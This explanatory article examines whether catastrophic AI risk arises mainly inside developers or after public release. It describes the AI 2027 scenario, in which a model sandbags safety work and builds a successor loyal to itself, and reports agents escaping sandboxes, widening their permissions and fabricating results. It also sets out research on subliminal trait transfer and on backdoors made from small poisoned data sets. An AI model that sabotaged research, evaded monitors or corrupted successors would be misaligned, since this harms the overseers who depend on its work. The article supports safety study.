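# Internal versus External Deployment as the Main Source of Catastrophic AI Risk

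## What internal and external deployment are, and what it means for risk to arise in one of them

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it, while external deployment means making it available to customers, partners, governments or the public. Systems are often deployed internally first, and some are never released to the public. For example, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

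Developers' safety policies and much early regulation were based on the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. In a growing body of work, researchers argue that the gravest risks arise earlier, inside the companies, where AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Others argue that danger grows with the number of users and agents, nearly all of which are outside the companies.

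Six terms recur in this debate. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and the web. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or an illegitimate seizure of power. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. It requires no malice, because a badly designed training exercise may reward the wrong behaviour. Scheming is a model's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Misuse is people's deliberate use of a model to do harm.

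### Definitions and stages

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A system includes a model and the prompts and databases around it, so the same model can be deployed internally and externally at the same time. For example, customers may use it through a filtered product while engineers run it without the filters in the company's own codebase. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives nearly the same definition but excludes tools still under construction, because an internally deployed system already performs tasks and produces value for the company.

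OpenAI published its own division of a model's life in November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages:

- **Research.** Staff train, test and use models in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a program can reach.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the models for practical work.
- **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company get access.

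At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and the protections differ by stage. During research, the company does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies on containment and monitoring and cuts whole training clusters off from the internet. Once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary in the Chinese technology press. The company then relies more on the model's alignment, safeguards in the surrounding system and live monitoring.

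These stages do not quite match the researchers' definitions. OpenAI's research stage covers using models as well as training them. An agent that runs experiments in a sandbox is already doing productive work for the company, so it counts as internally deployed under Kwon and Casper's test, even though OpenAI places this work in the research stage.

### How the two settings differ

Before release, a developer usually trains a model to refuse harmful requests, adds content filters and restricts certain uses. Many of these safeguards may be missing when the company uses the model internally. Kwon and Casper give the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use in research because an unrestricted model is more useful there. Stix and colleagues expect weaker safeguards in-house because safeguards often reduce capability, and because an unsafe product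 damages a company's reputation with customers in a way that an unsafe internal tool does not. They presented this as an inference in 2025, since companies had published very little about their internal systems. OpenAI's account of November 2026 complicates that inference, because the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A developer may therefore watch an internal model more closely than its public counterpart, even if the internal model refuses less.

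Internal and external deployment also differ in access. Customers reach a model through a metered interface with limited permissions, and the developer logs what they do. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, connect it to new tools or let it call on other AI systems. The internal system may also read private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Stix and colleagues add that, unless someone sets limits, it could have permission to alter its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), its oversight mechanisms, or those of its successors. Kwon and Casper contrast such a system with an external chatbot that cannot run code on company servers. That contrast is weaker now that customers run their own agents; OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works on the customer's computer. The remaining difference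 is that a customer's agent can damage the customer's systems and whatever they connect to, whereas an internal agent may be able to change the developer's models.

AI research is the application that matters most for catastrophic risk. Internal systems help to design experiments, write code and analyse results used to develop the next model. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because choices inside a company determine which systems customers will get, and when. They also consider other sensitive applications, such as analysing the private behaviour of millions of users to hold their attention.

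Finally, outsiders see far less of internal use. When a released product misbehaves, users report it, researchers study it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its weaknesses. A system that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny, and regulators, whose rules also have gaps on internal use, learn mainly what the company chooses to tell them. Outside access has improved somewhat since Kwon and Casper wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will assess its safeguards from within. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that these first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use. But the access is narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;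 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### The advantages of keeping a model inside

None of this by itself makes internal deployment more dangerous than external deployment. In-house, a developer has far fewer users to watch, knows who they are, and controls the machines the system runs on. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a company can accept risks in-house that it would not accept in public, because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers.

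OpenAI's actions in August 2026 illustrate what such control allows. The month before, its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any workload that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It restored a more limited route for running code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also extended a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity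 unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing it covers. IT之家 reports that by November a central control could stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

A developer would find it much harder to do this to its customers. Businesses may depend on the service from hour to hour, and their agents do much of their work on machines the developer does not own. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot switch off the copies that others run.

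Internal use can also serve as a small trial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. If OpenAI had released the model straight to customers, they would have discovered those failures instead.

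These advantages last only as long as containment does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an escape from internal testing is like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Containment also does not address flaws hidden in an agent's work. Monitors and off-switches act on behaviour such as opening files or contacting servers. If an agent instead falsifies an experiment, or slips a flaw into training code that looks sound, the staff may accept its work and carry the fault into the next model themselves. How far a small staff and a controlled environment protect anyone depends largely on which of these two kinds of failure is more likely.

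### METR's argument that danger precedes release

In January 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a short argument against relying on tests before public release. Such tests suit products whose main danger falls on the consumer, as with crash tests for cars or clinical trials for medical devices. They would suit AI as well if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. But a powerful model, METR argued, can endanger people who never use it, and can do so while it is still inside the company. METR described three ways in which this could happen:

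- Thieves may steal the weights and use the model for harm. Testing before release does little against them.
- Employees may misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. A test that comes after the internal use has begun does nothing to stop them.
- An agent with unintended goals may sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. It may do so during training or internal use, before the test takes place.

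Societies already demand strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the result. METR wanted the same for developers whose models could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It recommended that they forecast dangerous capabilities before training, test for them before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights, and monitor internal use. It also recommended that they disclose how they make such decisions and that whistleblowers get stronger protection.

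METR also observed that some of these steps are easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, which ends the risks of that use. But once the company has trained it, thieves may take the weights even if nobody runs the model again. Theft therefore doesn't fit neatly into either deployment setting, because possessing the weights is enough to create the risk.

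OpenAI has since accepted much of the premise. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

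METR's argument shows that an unreleased model can't be assumed safe, but it does not show that most of the danger arises before release. METR did not estimate how likely any of the three routes is. It also agreed that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Comparing the risks of internal and external deployment requires deciding what to compare and then gathering more evidence.

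### Three readings of the question

The claim that catastrophic risk arises mainly in internal deployment can mean at least three things. It may mean that most of the damage would happen inside the company or through systems in use there. It may mean that an internal use of AI would start the catastrophe, wherever the damage later fell. Or it may mean that effort spent on internal deployment would prevent more catastrophes than the same effort spent elsewhere.

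A hypothetical case shows how these can differ. Suppose a developer asks an internal agent to select training data for a successor model. The agent is misaligned and includes examples that teach the successor to weaken security controls whenever a rare phrase appears. Staff test the successor without encountering the phrase, then release the model. A year later, it manages equipment for thousands of customers, including electricity and water companies. The phrase spreads through a shared software update, controls fail in many places at once, and a great many people die.

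In this case the harm is external and its origin is internal. The best place to prevent it depends on facts not given in the story. Suppose that, without precautions, 100 such corruptions would end in catastrophe, that an audit of training data inside the company would catch 60 of them, and that strict limits on what customers' agents may control would block 80. It would then be better to intervene outside the company. If the audit caught 90 and the limits blocked 30, it would be better to intervene inside. The effort required also matters, since one company can run an audit but thousands of customers would have to impose limits. Using both measures would prevent more catastrophes than using either alone. With the first set of figures, and if the measures fail independently of each other, the audit would leave 40 cases and the limits would stop all but 8 of those.

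The origin reading should attribute a risk to internal deployment only if an AI system in use inside the company caused it. Without this restriction the reading becomes trivial, because every model comes from inside a company and any misaligned act by a released model could be traced back to its developer. The invented case meets the restriction because an agent working inside the company tampered with the data. If human engineers had made an honest mistake in designing the training, with no AI system involved, the fault would lie in development, and restricting the internal use of models would not have prevented it.

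A risk can also originate in external deployment but first cause damage in internal deployment. For example, a customer might use a released agent to fill the web with misleading documents, the developer might collect these as training data, and a later internal model might sabotage research as a result.

Writers often switch between these readings without saying so. When Kwon and Casper call internal deployment upstream, they are making a claim about where risk originates. METR objects to testing at the point of release because the test comes too late to prevent some harms, which is a claim about prevention. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test but had an outside victim, so people can cite it for either setting unless they say which reading they mean.

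### Hard cases at the boundary

A model under evaluation is not yet doing useful work, so Kwon and Casper's lower limit would exclude it from internal deployment, and OpenAI places it in the research stage. Its risks still belong to the internal setting, because the test may give the model tools and a task, the developer controls the environment, and the developer's staff have to notice when something goes wrong. Behaviour in tests is an imperfect sample of behaviour in use, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, of December 2026, reports that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

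Outsiders sometimes carry out the evaluation. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to examine the unreleased Astra before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Stix and colleagues count government partners, outside testers and artists in early-access programmes among the possible internal users of a model, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that reserves internal deployment for the developing organisation. A workable rule is to classify access by whose purposes it serves. Under this rule, testing a model to answer the developer's questions counts as internal use, while partners who use the model for their own business count as customers.

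By that rule, releasing a model to a few partners is external deployment. Kwon and Casper's reading of the California and New York statutes supports this, since both define deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party. Such a release still resembles internal deployment in that the users are few and known to the developer, and the public may hear little of what they do. The main difference is that the developer no longer controls the environment, so an error in a partner's network can do damage that the developer cannot contain.

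If an AI developer buys access to another company's model and uses it to run agents that work on its own next model, the seller has deployed the model externally. Strictly speaking, the buyer has not deployed it internally, because the buyer did not develop it. But the agents have access to the buyer's private code and training runs, and they could corrupt that next model just as an internal agent could. The danger comes from using AI to build AI, which usually happens at the company that made the tool.

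A model on a government's own servers is externally deployed by definition. It also meets the narrower test in a proposed American federal law, which Kwon and Casper quote, that the model be "outside the custody of the developer". The developer may lose the ability to see what the model does and to stop it. The public can't observe this use as it can that of ordinary products, because a government can keep it secret. Stix and colleagues mention, but do not explore, the possibility that states might absorb or partly nationalise frontier developers. Deployment on the same servers would then be internal, because the government would be both the developer and the user.

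## The argument that AI agents inside a company could corrupt the models they help to build

If AI agents do much of the work of building the next model, a misaligned agent could shape that model's aims before any customer has used it. This is the most developed argument for placing catastrophic risk inside the developer. Stix and colleagues treat this kind of corruption as one of their two main threats. A company might unknowingly use scheming systems to automate its AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers, and those systems could gain access and resources as they worked.

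The argument has five premises:

1. Agents inside the company do work that determines a successor model's aims.
2. At least one of those agents has a lasting misaligned aim, meaning one that persists from task to task.
3. The agent's influence on the successor survives the training that follows.
4. The staff do not notice in time to prevent it.
5. The successor gains enough reach to cause a catastrophe.

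The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true, and the evidence for them is uneven. Agents clearly do a lot of development work already, but there is almost no evidence yet that any of them has a lasting misaligned aim.

### Agent-4 and Agent-5 in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story, gives a complete version of the argument. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. By mid-2027 its model Agent-3 does most of the coding and experimental work. The staff can check Agent-3's honesty only on narrow technical questions, so training has taught it to produce results that look good to them, though it is not plotting against the company. Agent-3 helps to align the next model, Agent-4, but fails for much the same reason as the staff, who also cannot reliably tell success from failure.

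Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it ends up with drives to advance AI research and to gain knowledge and influence. It treats the company's written specification of good behaviour as a constraint to work around. When the company has it design Agent-5, it tries to build a model that serves Agent-4 but appears to follow the specification. It does most of its assigned work properly, because poor work would prompt the staff to retrain it. It deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and on capability research that would lead the company to replace it.

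The staff partly catch it, because Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes that read the model's internal activity also raise alarms, although such probes often give false alarms. A committee of company and government representatives hears the case for stopping. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and in one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recalls the other ending, in which the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

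AI 2027 illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. AI 2027 describes its account of the models' aims as speculation, and its median forecast for superhuman coders was moved back by a year and a half in July 2025. But the story is specific enough to show where the argument might fail. It also shows that the premise about detection has to cover warnings that people see and discount. OpenBrain's staff do notice something, and the catastrophe happens because the committee will not act on ambiguous evidence.

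### How an agent could influence its successor

An agent could corrupt a successor most directly through the training code. During much of training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. An agent that writes or edits this program can change what the successor learns to pursue. For example, if staff want to reward code that works, but the program rewards any code that passes a fixed set of tests, the successor may learn to pass tests by whatever means it can. Engineers also make mistakes like this, so staff might mistake an agent's sabotage for an ordinary error.

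Agents may also write example answers or select documents for another model's training data, or grade that model's answers to provide its reward. A grader with a slight but consistent bias could push that model in one direction over many thousands of examples, even if each grade looked reasonable by itself.

An agent that runs safety tests can affect which version of a successor the company keeps, even though the tests do not alter the model itself. Developers train and compare many versions, and if the agent reports a flawed one as safe, the staff may build on it.

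Agents that choose and report experiments have the slowest influence, and perhaps the hardest to trace. Such an agent might never propose the experiment most likely to reveal a problem, or it might put little effort into a promising safety method and then report that the method failed. The sabotage would not appear in any code or data. Agent-4 works largely in this way, and Anthropic's list of sabotage pathways includes some similar tactics.

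Even if people decide what the next model should be like and agents only carry out instructions, the agents could still influence its aims. Somebody has to turn the written specification into examples, scores and tests, and the model's behaviour comes from those. Stix and colleagues note that in early 2025 the International AI Safety Report already listed writing training software and generating and curating training data among developers' uses of AI.

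An AI agent can influence a stronger model by writing a small amount of training data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples. In a simulated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour, the resulting model scored 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version that Anthropic released. Humans chose the ten failures and the audit, and Sonnet's influence was benign, but a developer that relied on this method would be relying on the aims of the model that wrote the data.

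### Whether any agent has a lasting misaligned aim

Most of the misbehaviour researchers have caught in AI agents is aimed at the task they were given. In the main part of their study, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Opus 4.8 devise training methods that would score well on safety benchmarks. A monitor examined all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise in the scoring would produce a better result. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step. (Some cases fell into more than one group.) All of this could raise the agent's score on its current task, and none of it required a goal beyond that task. A model that left notes for later versions of itself is a partial exception.

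This record would look much the same if a few agents did have lasting aims, because such agents would have reason to behave well wherever they might be caught. Agent-4 does its work for this reason. But if the theory predicts good behaviour, then good behaviour is not evidence against it, and its defenders need some other evidence in its favour.

*AI 2027* describes a possible mechanism. Acquiring information and resources helps with almost any task, so training tends to reward it. At first the agent may pursue these things in order to be helpful. But reasoning back to that purpose takes computation and sometimes gets in the way. Further training may gradually remove this step, so that the agent pursues information and resources for their own sake.

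Some experimental evidence also suggests that a model can develop a preference for continuing to exist without being directly trained to have one. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goal. Although the statements expressed no preferences, models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. In a written scenario that gave models control over a successor, those that had learned to identify with something that can exist in several copies tended to build the successor as their own continuation. Both results are answers to hypothetical questions from models that had been trained to adopt these self-descriptions. They make the premise less strange, but they do not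 show that any agent working inside a company has such a preference or would pursue it in secret.

A weaker form of the argument does not assume that the agent has a lasting aim. An agent that only pursues high scores could overstate a safety result to finish its task, and the staff could then build on a flawed model. Agent-3's failure with Agent-4 is similar. On present evidence, careless corruption seems more likely than scheming, since researchers have already seen the behaviour that would cause it. It is probably also less dangerous, because the errors would not all push the successor in the same direction, and staff could find more of them if the agent was not trying to hide them.

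### Whether the influence survives later training

An agent that did want to pass on its aims would need to know how to give a new model a chosen set of aims, which its developers had failed to work out. In the story, OpenBrain's staff cannot reliably align Agent-4, and Agent-4 has the same difficulty with Agent-5. Agent-4 overcomes this because it has a vast research force and a simple objective for its successor. Today's agents have no comparable resources. An agent that could not control the result might even have reason not to tamper with its successor, since a model with unpredictable aims could threaten the agent's aims as much as the company's.

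Spoiling the company's alignment work is easier, though, than steering a successor toward particular goals, and the successor would still be dangerous to people. Traits may also pass from one model to the next through ordinary training data, without any model planning it. If that happens reliably, a misaligned model would not have to solve the alignment problem to pass on its traits.

Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences. They then filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on them, and the student came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reported that the preference passed between models built from the same base model, the general model that a developer trains first and then adapts.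 It did not pass between models with different bases, for example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model from Alibaba.

The proposed explanation accounts for why the shared base matters. Two copies of a model start from identical weights, and giving one a trait moves its weights slightly. When the second copy learns to imitate the first's outputs, even if they are only numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction, so it can acquire the trait too.

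Later experiments extended the finding to more complicated traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences with no names or French in them. The student answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess task that a model could win only by hacking the game. Students trained only on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the unmodified model. These results are more relevant to scheming than a preference for owls is, because a schemer's behaviour would also depend on circumstances. But the researchers used simpler stand-ins for scheming, which is hard to produce and measure reliably, and the strength of the effect varied a great deal with the training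 set-up.

The requirement for a shared base is less strict than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer, though much weaker, between small models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any comparison model did, and the median increase in those students' probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students passed that test, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

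Agent-3 and Agent-4 share their initial training, so a trait might pass between them as traits did in these experiments. The effect would probably be faint between Agent-4 and Agent-5, because Agent-5 has a substantially different architecture. Agent-4 would have to transfer its aims through deliberate research, so it would again face the alignment problem. Real developers also adapt one base model several times before they train a new one. Unplanned transfer is therefore a greater concern within a family of models than between families.

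In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait fades as it passes through a longer series of models. They trained a model to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers generated by the first. They continued for ten generations, training each new copy on the previous copy's numbers. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The figures do not describe a typical case, because the researchers chose two of their three starting models partly for producing plenty of usable number data. The later models also did not undergo the varied and extensive training that a commercial developer would apply.

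Researchers disagree about whether the effect would survive such training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only under LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights. It also largely vanished when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model while adjusting all its weights, so the effect exists but may not be dependable. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determine its size. Data from a well-aligned model might therefore push a student back towards good behaviour.

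An internal AI agent with access to only a tiny share of a successor's training data might be able to plant a simple response in it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. Adding 250 such documents created a working backdoor at every model size, while adding 100 did not, so a larger dataset did not dilute the attack. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

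The backdoors in these main experiments made a model produce nonsense, and it would take much more to make a successor pursue a goal across many situations. In further tests, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model switch languages, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened it. How long the backdoor lasted varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain why.

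In all the transfer and poisoning experiments, people inserted the trait or trigger and arranged the training. No model decided to alter a successor, worked out which data would do so, or hid what it was doing. The experiments support the claim that corruption can survive some later training, but they provide little evidence about how likely an agent is to try to corrupt a successor.

### Whether the staff would notice

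The same experiments give some reason to expect that staff would miss a corrupted successor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests may never reveal the backdoor. Filters that search training data for suspicious content find nothing in a list of numbers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions from their tenth-generation models, the models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but a measure of their internal activity still detected the trait on every prompt.

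That last result also points to a defence, because a developer can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Vo and colleagues built their measure from models they knew favoured owls, but a company would not know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying a transmitted trait without specifying it in advance. If such methods work on the largest models, the premise becomes considerably weaker.

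Repeated sabotage also gives the staff more chances to catch it. If an agent had to commit 50 separate acts of sabotage, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, it would escape detection only about 8 per cent of the time. But the chances may not be independent. A monitor that fails to recognise a technique the first time will probably fail the next 49 times as well. The danger grows when the monitor and the agent share the same weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed it for cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring itself.

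A company that detects a problem also has to act on it. OpenAI halted much of its internal agent work in August 2026, but only after its models had broken into another company's systems. The evidence against Agent-4 consists of odd test results and alarms that might be false, and a company with a rival close behind would find it much harder to halt work on that basis.

### Whether the successor gains enough reach

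A corrupted successor begins as a program on its developer's computers, so the company can restrict its access or retire it. Rival companies' models could also help to expose or resist it. Each model may be only slightly more capable than the last, in which case early failures would do limited damage. *AI 2027* instead assumes one dominant company and very large jumps in capability between models.

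But a company builds a successor in order to use it. Agent-5 does not need to escape, because the committee grants it more autonomy as it proves useful. If a real successor passed its tests, the company could use it for the next round of research or provide it to customers and governments, which would give it the reach it lacked in the laboratory.

AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind. Such close competition would mean more independent systems to act as checks, but it would also give the leader less time to investigate a warning. How capable a successor becomes before anyone can correct it depends heavily on the speed of automated research.

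### The same agents can also do safety research

The argument so far covers only the harm internal agents might do, but they can also make their successors safer. Chen and colleagues measured this most directly. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and flattery of users, and set five agents to work on each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to choose its next attempt. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

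For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, so a company has little reason to keep people in charge of directing such work.

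This is a serious objection to any version of the argument that treats automated research as purely dangerous. How strong it is depends on the kind of failure. The ten failures in the study all have established tests, so the agents' work is easy to check. No test exists for an unknown aim in a successor, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need a test to measure improvement against. They also expect alignment to advance more slowly than capability when failures appear only in tasks that last for days. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers become dangerous on work that people cannot judge well, where errors can go unnoticed. OpenBrain follows a similar plan of using each model to align the next, and the plan fails when the staff can no longer tell good safety work from bad.

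### Which premise the conclusion depends on most

Multiplying the premises' probabilities together shows which disagreements matter. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each central figure is the probability that a premise holds for one successor model, given that the earlier ones hold. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe as that premise's probability varies across its range and the others stay at their central figures.

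| Premise | Central figure | Range | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do work that determines the successor's aims | 90% | 80–100% | 0.58–0.72% |
| Some such agent has a lasting misaligned aim | 20% | 2–60% | 0.06–1.9% |
| Its influence survives later training | 30% | 10–60% | 0.22–1.3% |
| The staff do not notice or act in time | 40% | 15–80% | 0.24–1.3% |
| The successor gains enough reach and causes a catastrophe | 30% | 10–60% | 0.22–1.3% |

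The central estimates multiply to 0.65 per cent, or about 1 in 150. Doubling any of them doubles the result, so the premise with the widest plausible range adds the most uncertainty. That is the premise that agents have a lasting misaligned aim, because the evidence on it is the thinnest. Moving from one end of its range to the other changes the result thirtyfold, compared with about sixfold for the premise that the influence survives. Someone who thinks that agents only ever cheat on the task in front of them will therefore think this kind of corruption unlikely, whatever they believe about subliminal learning.

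Simple multiplication can also mislead, because the later premises tend to be true or false together. Suppose that half of the agents with lasting aims are clumsy, with a 10 per cent chance of success at each of the last three steps. The other half are skilled, with a 50 per cent chance that their influence survives, a 70 per cent chance that the staff miss it, and a 50 per cent chance that the successor gains enough reach. The averages are the same as in the table, but the overall chance rises to 1.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the skilled agents. The argument therefore depends on how capable agents with lasting aims are, as well as on whether they exist, and it becomes stronger as models improve.

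A company also trains more than one successor, and ten independent successors at 0.65 per cent each would carry a combined risk of about 6 per cent. If safety research halved both the chance of a lasting misaligned aim and the chance that the staff miss the result, the risk for each successor would fall to 0.16 per cent. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* represents these opposing effects as two competing pools of AI labour, one cooperative and one uncooperative, each of which helps to build more of its own kind. The outcome depends on how fast each pool reproduces and on how often cooperative development produces an uncooperative system by mistake. A low risk for the next model is therefore little reassurance if each generation introduces more faults than it corrects.

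## What outside assessors and developers have found about internal agents

The last calculation used invented probabilities, but since late 2025 assessors have examined the agents that companies actually use. The broadest study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic has also assessed its own models several times, and METR has reviewed much of that work. Both organisations concluded that the agents they examined were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Both relied heavily on the agents being poor at concealment, and future agents may be better at it.

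### How METR examined four companies' agents

For an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They also gave METR non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR assessed each company at a point in time, rather than each model at its release, and designed the exercise to be repeatable. This follows from its January 2025 argument that a test before release may come too late.

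METR asked whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Its *Progress Report* (2026) shows that where progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or rebuilding an existing program, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

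Most of the evidence on motive came from real misbehaviour. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves wider permissions, fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done. METR drew the incidents from developers' published reports, companies' private disclosures and cheating on its own tasks. The total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because the number of tasks they attempted is not given and a company that looks harder for incidents will have more to disclose.

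METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Anthropic's research agents.

METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in words to solve hard problems, because their architecture does not allow long chains of step-by-step reasoning any other way. A monitor that reads this reasoning therefore has a good chance of detecting a harmful plan. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could have made the reasoning less informative even though it was easy to read.

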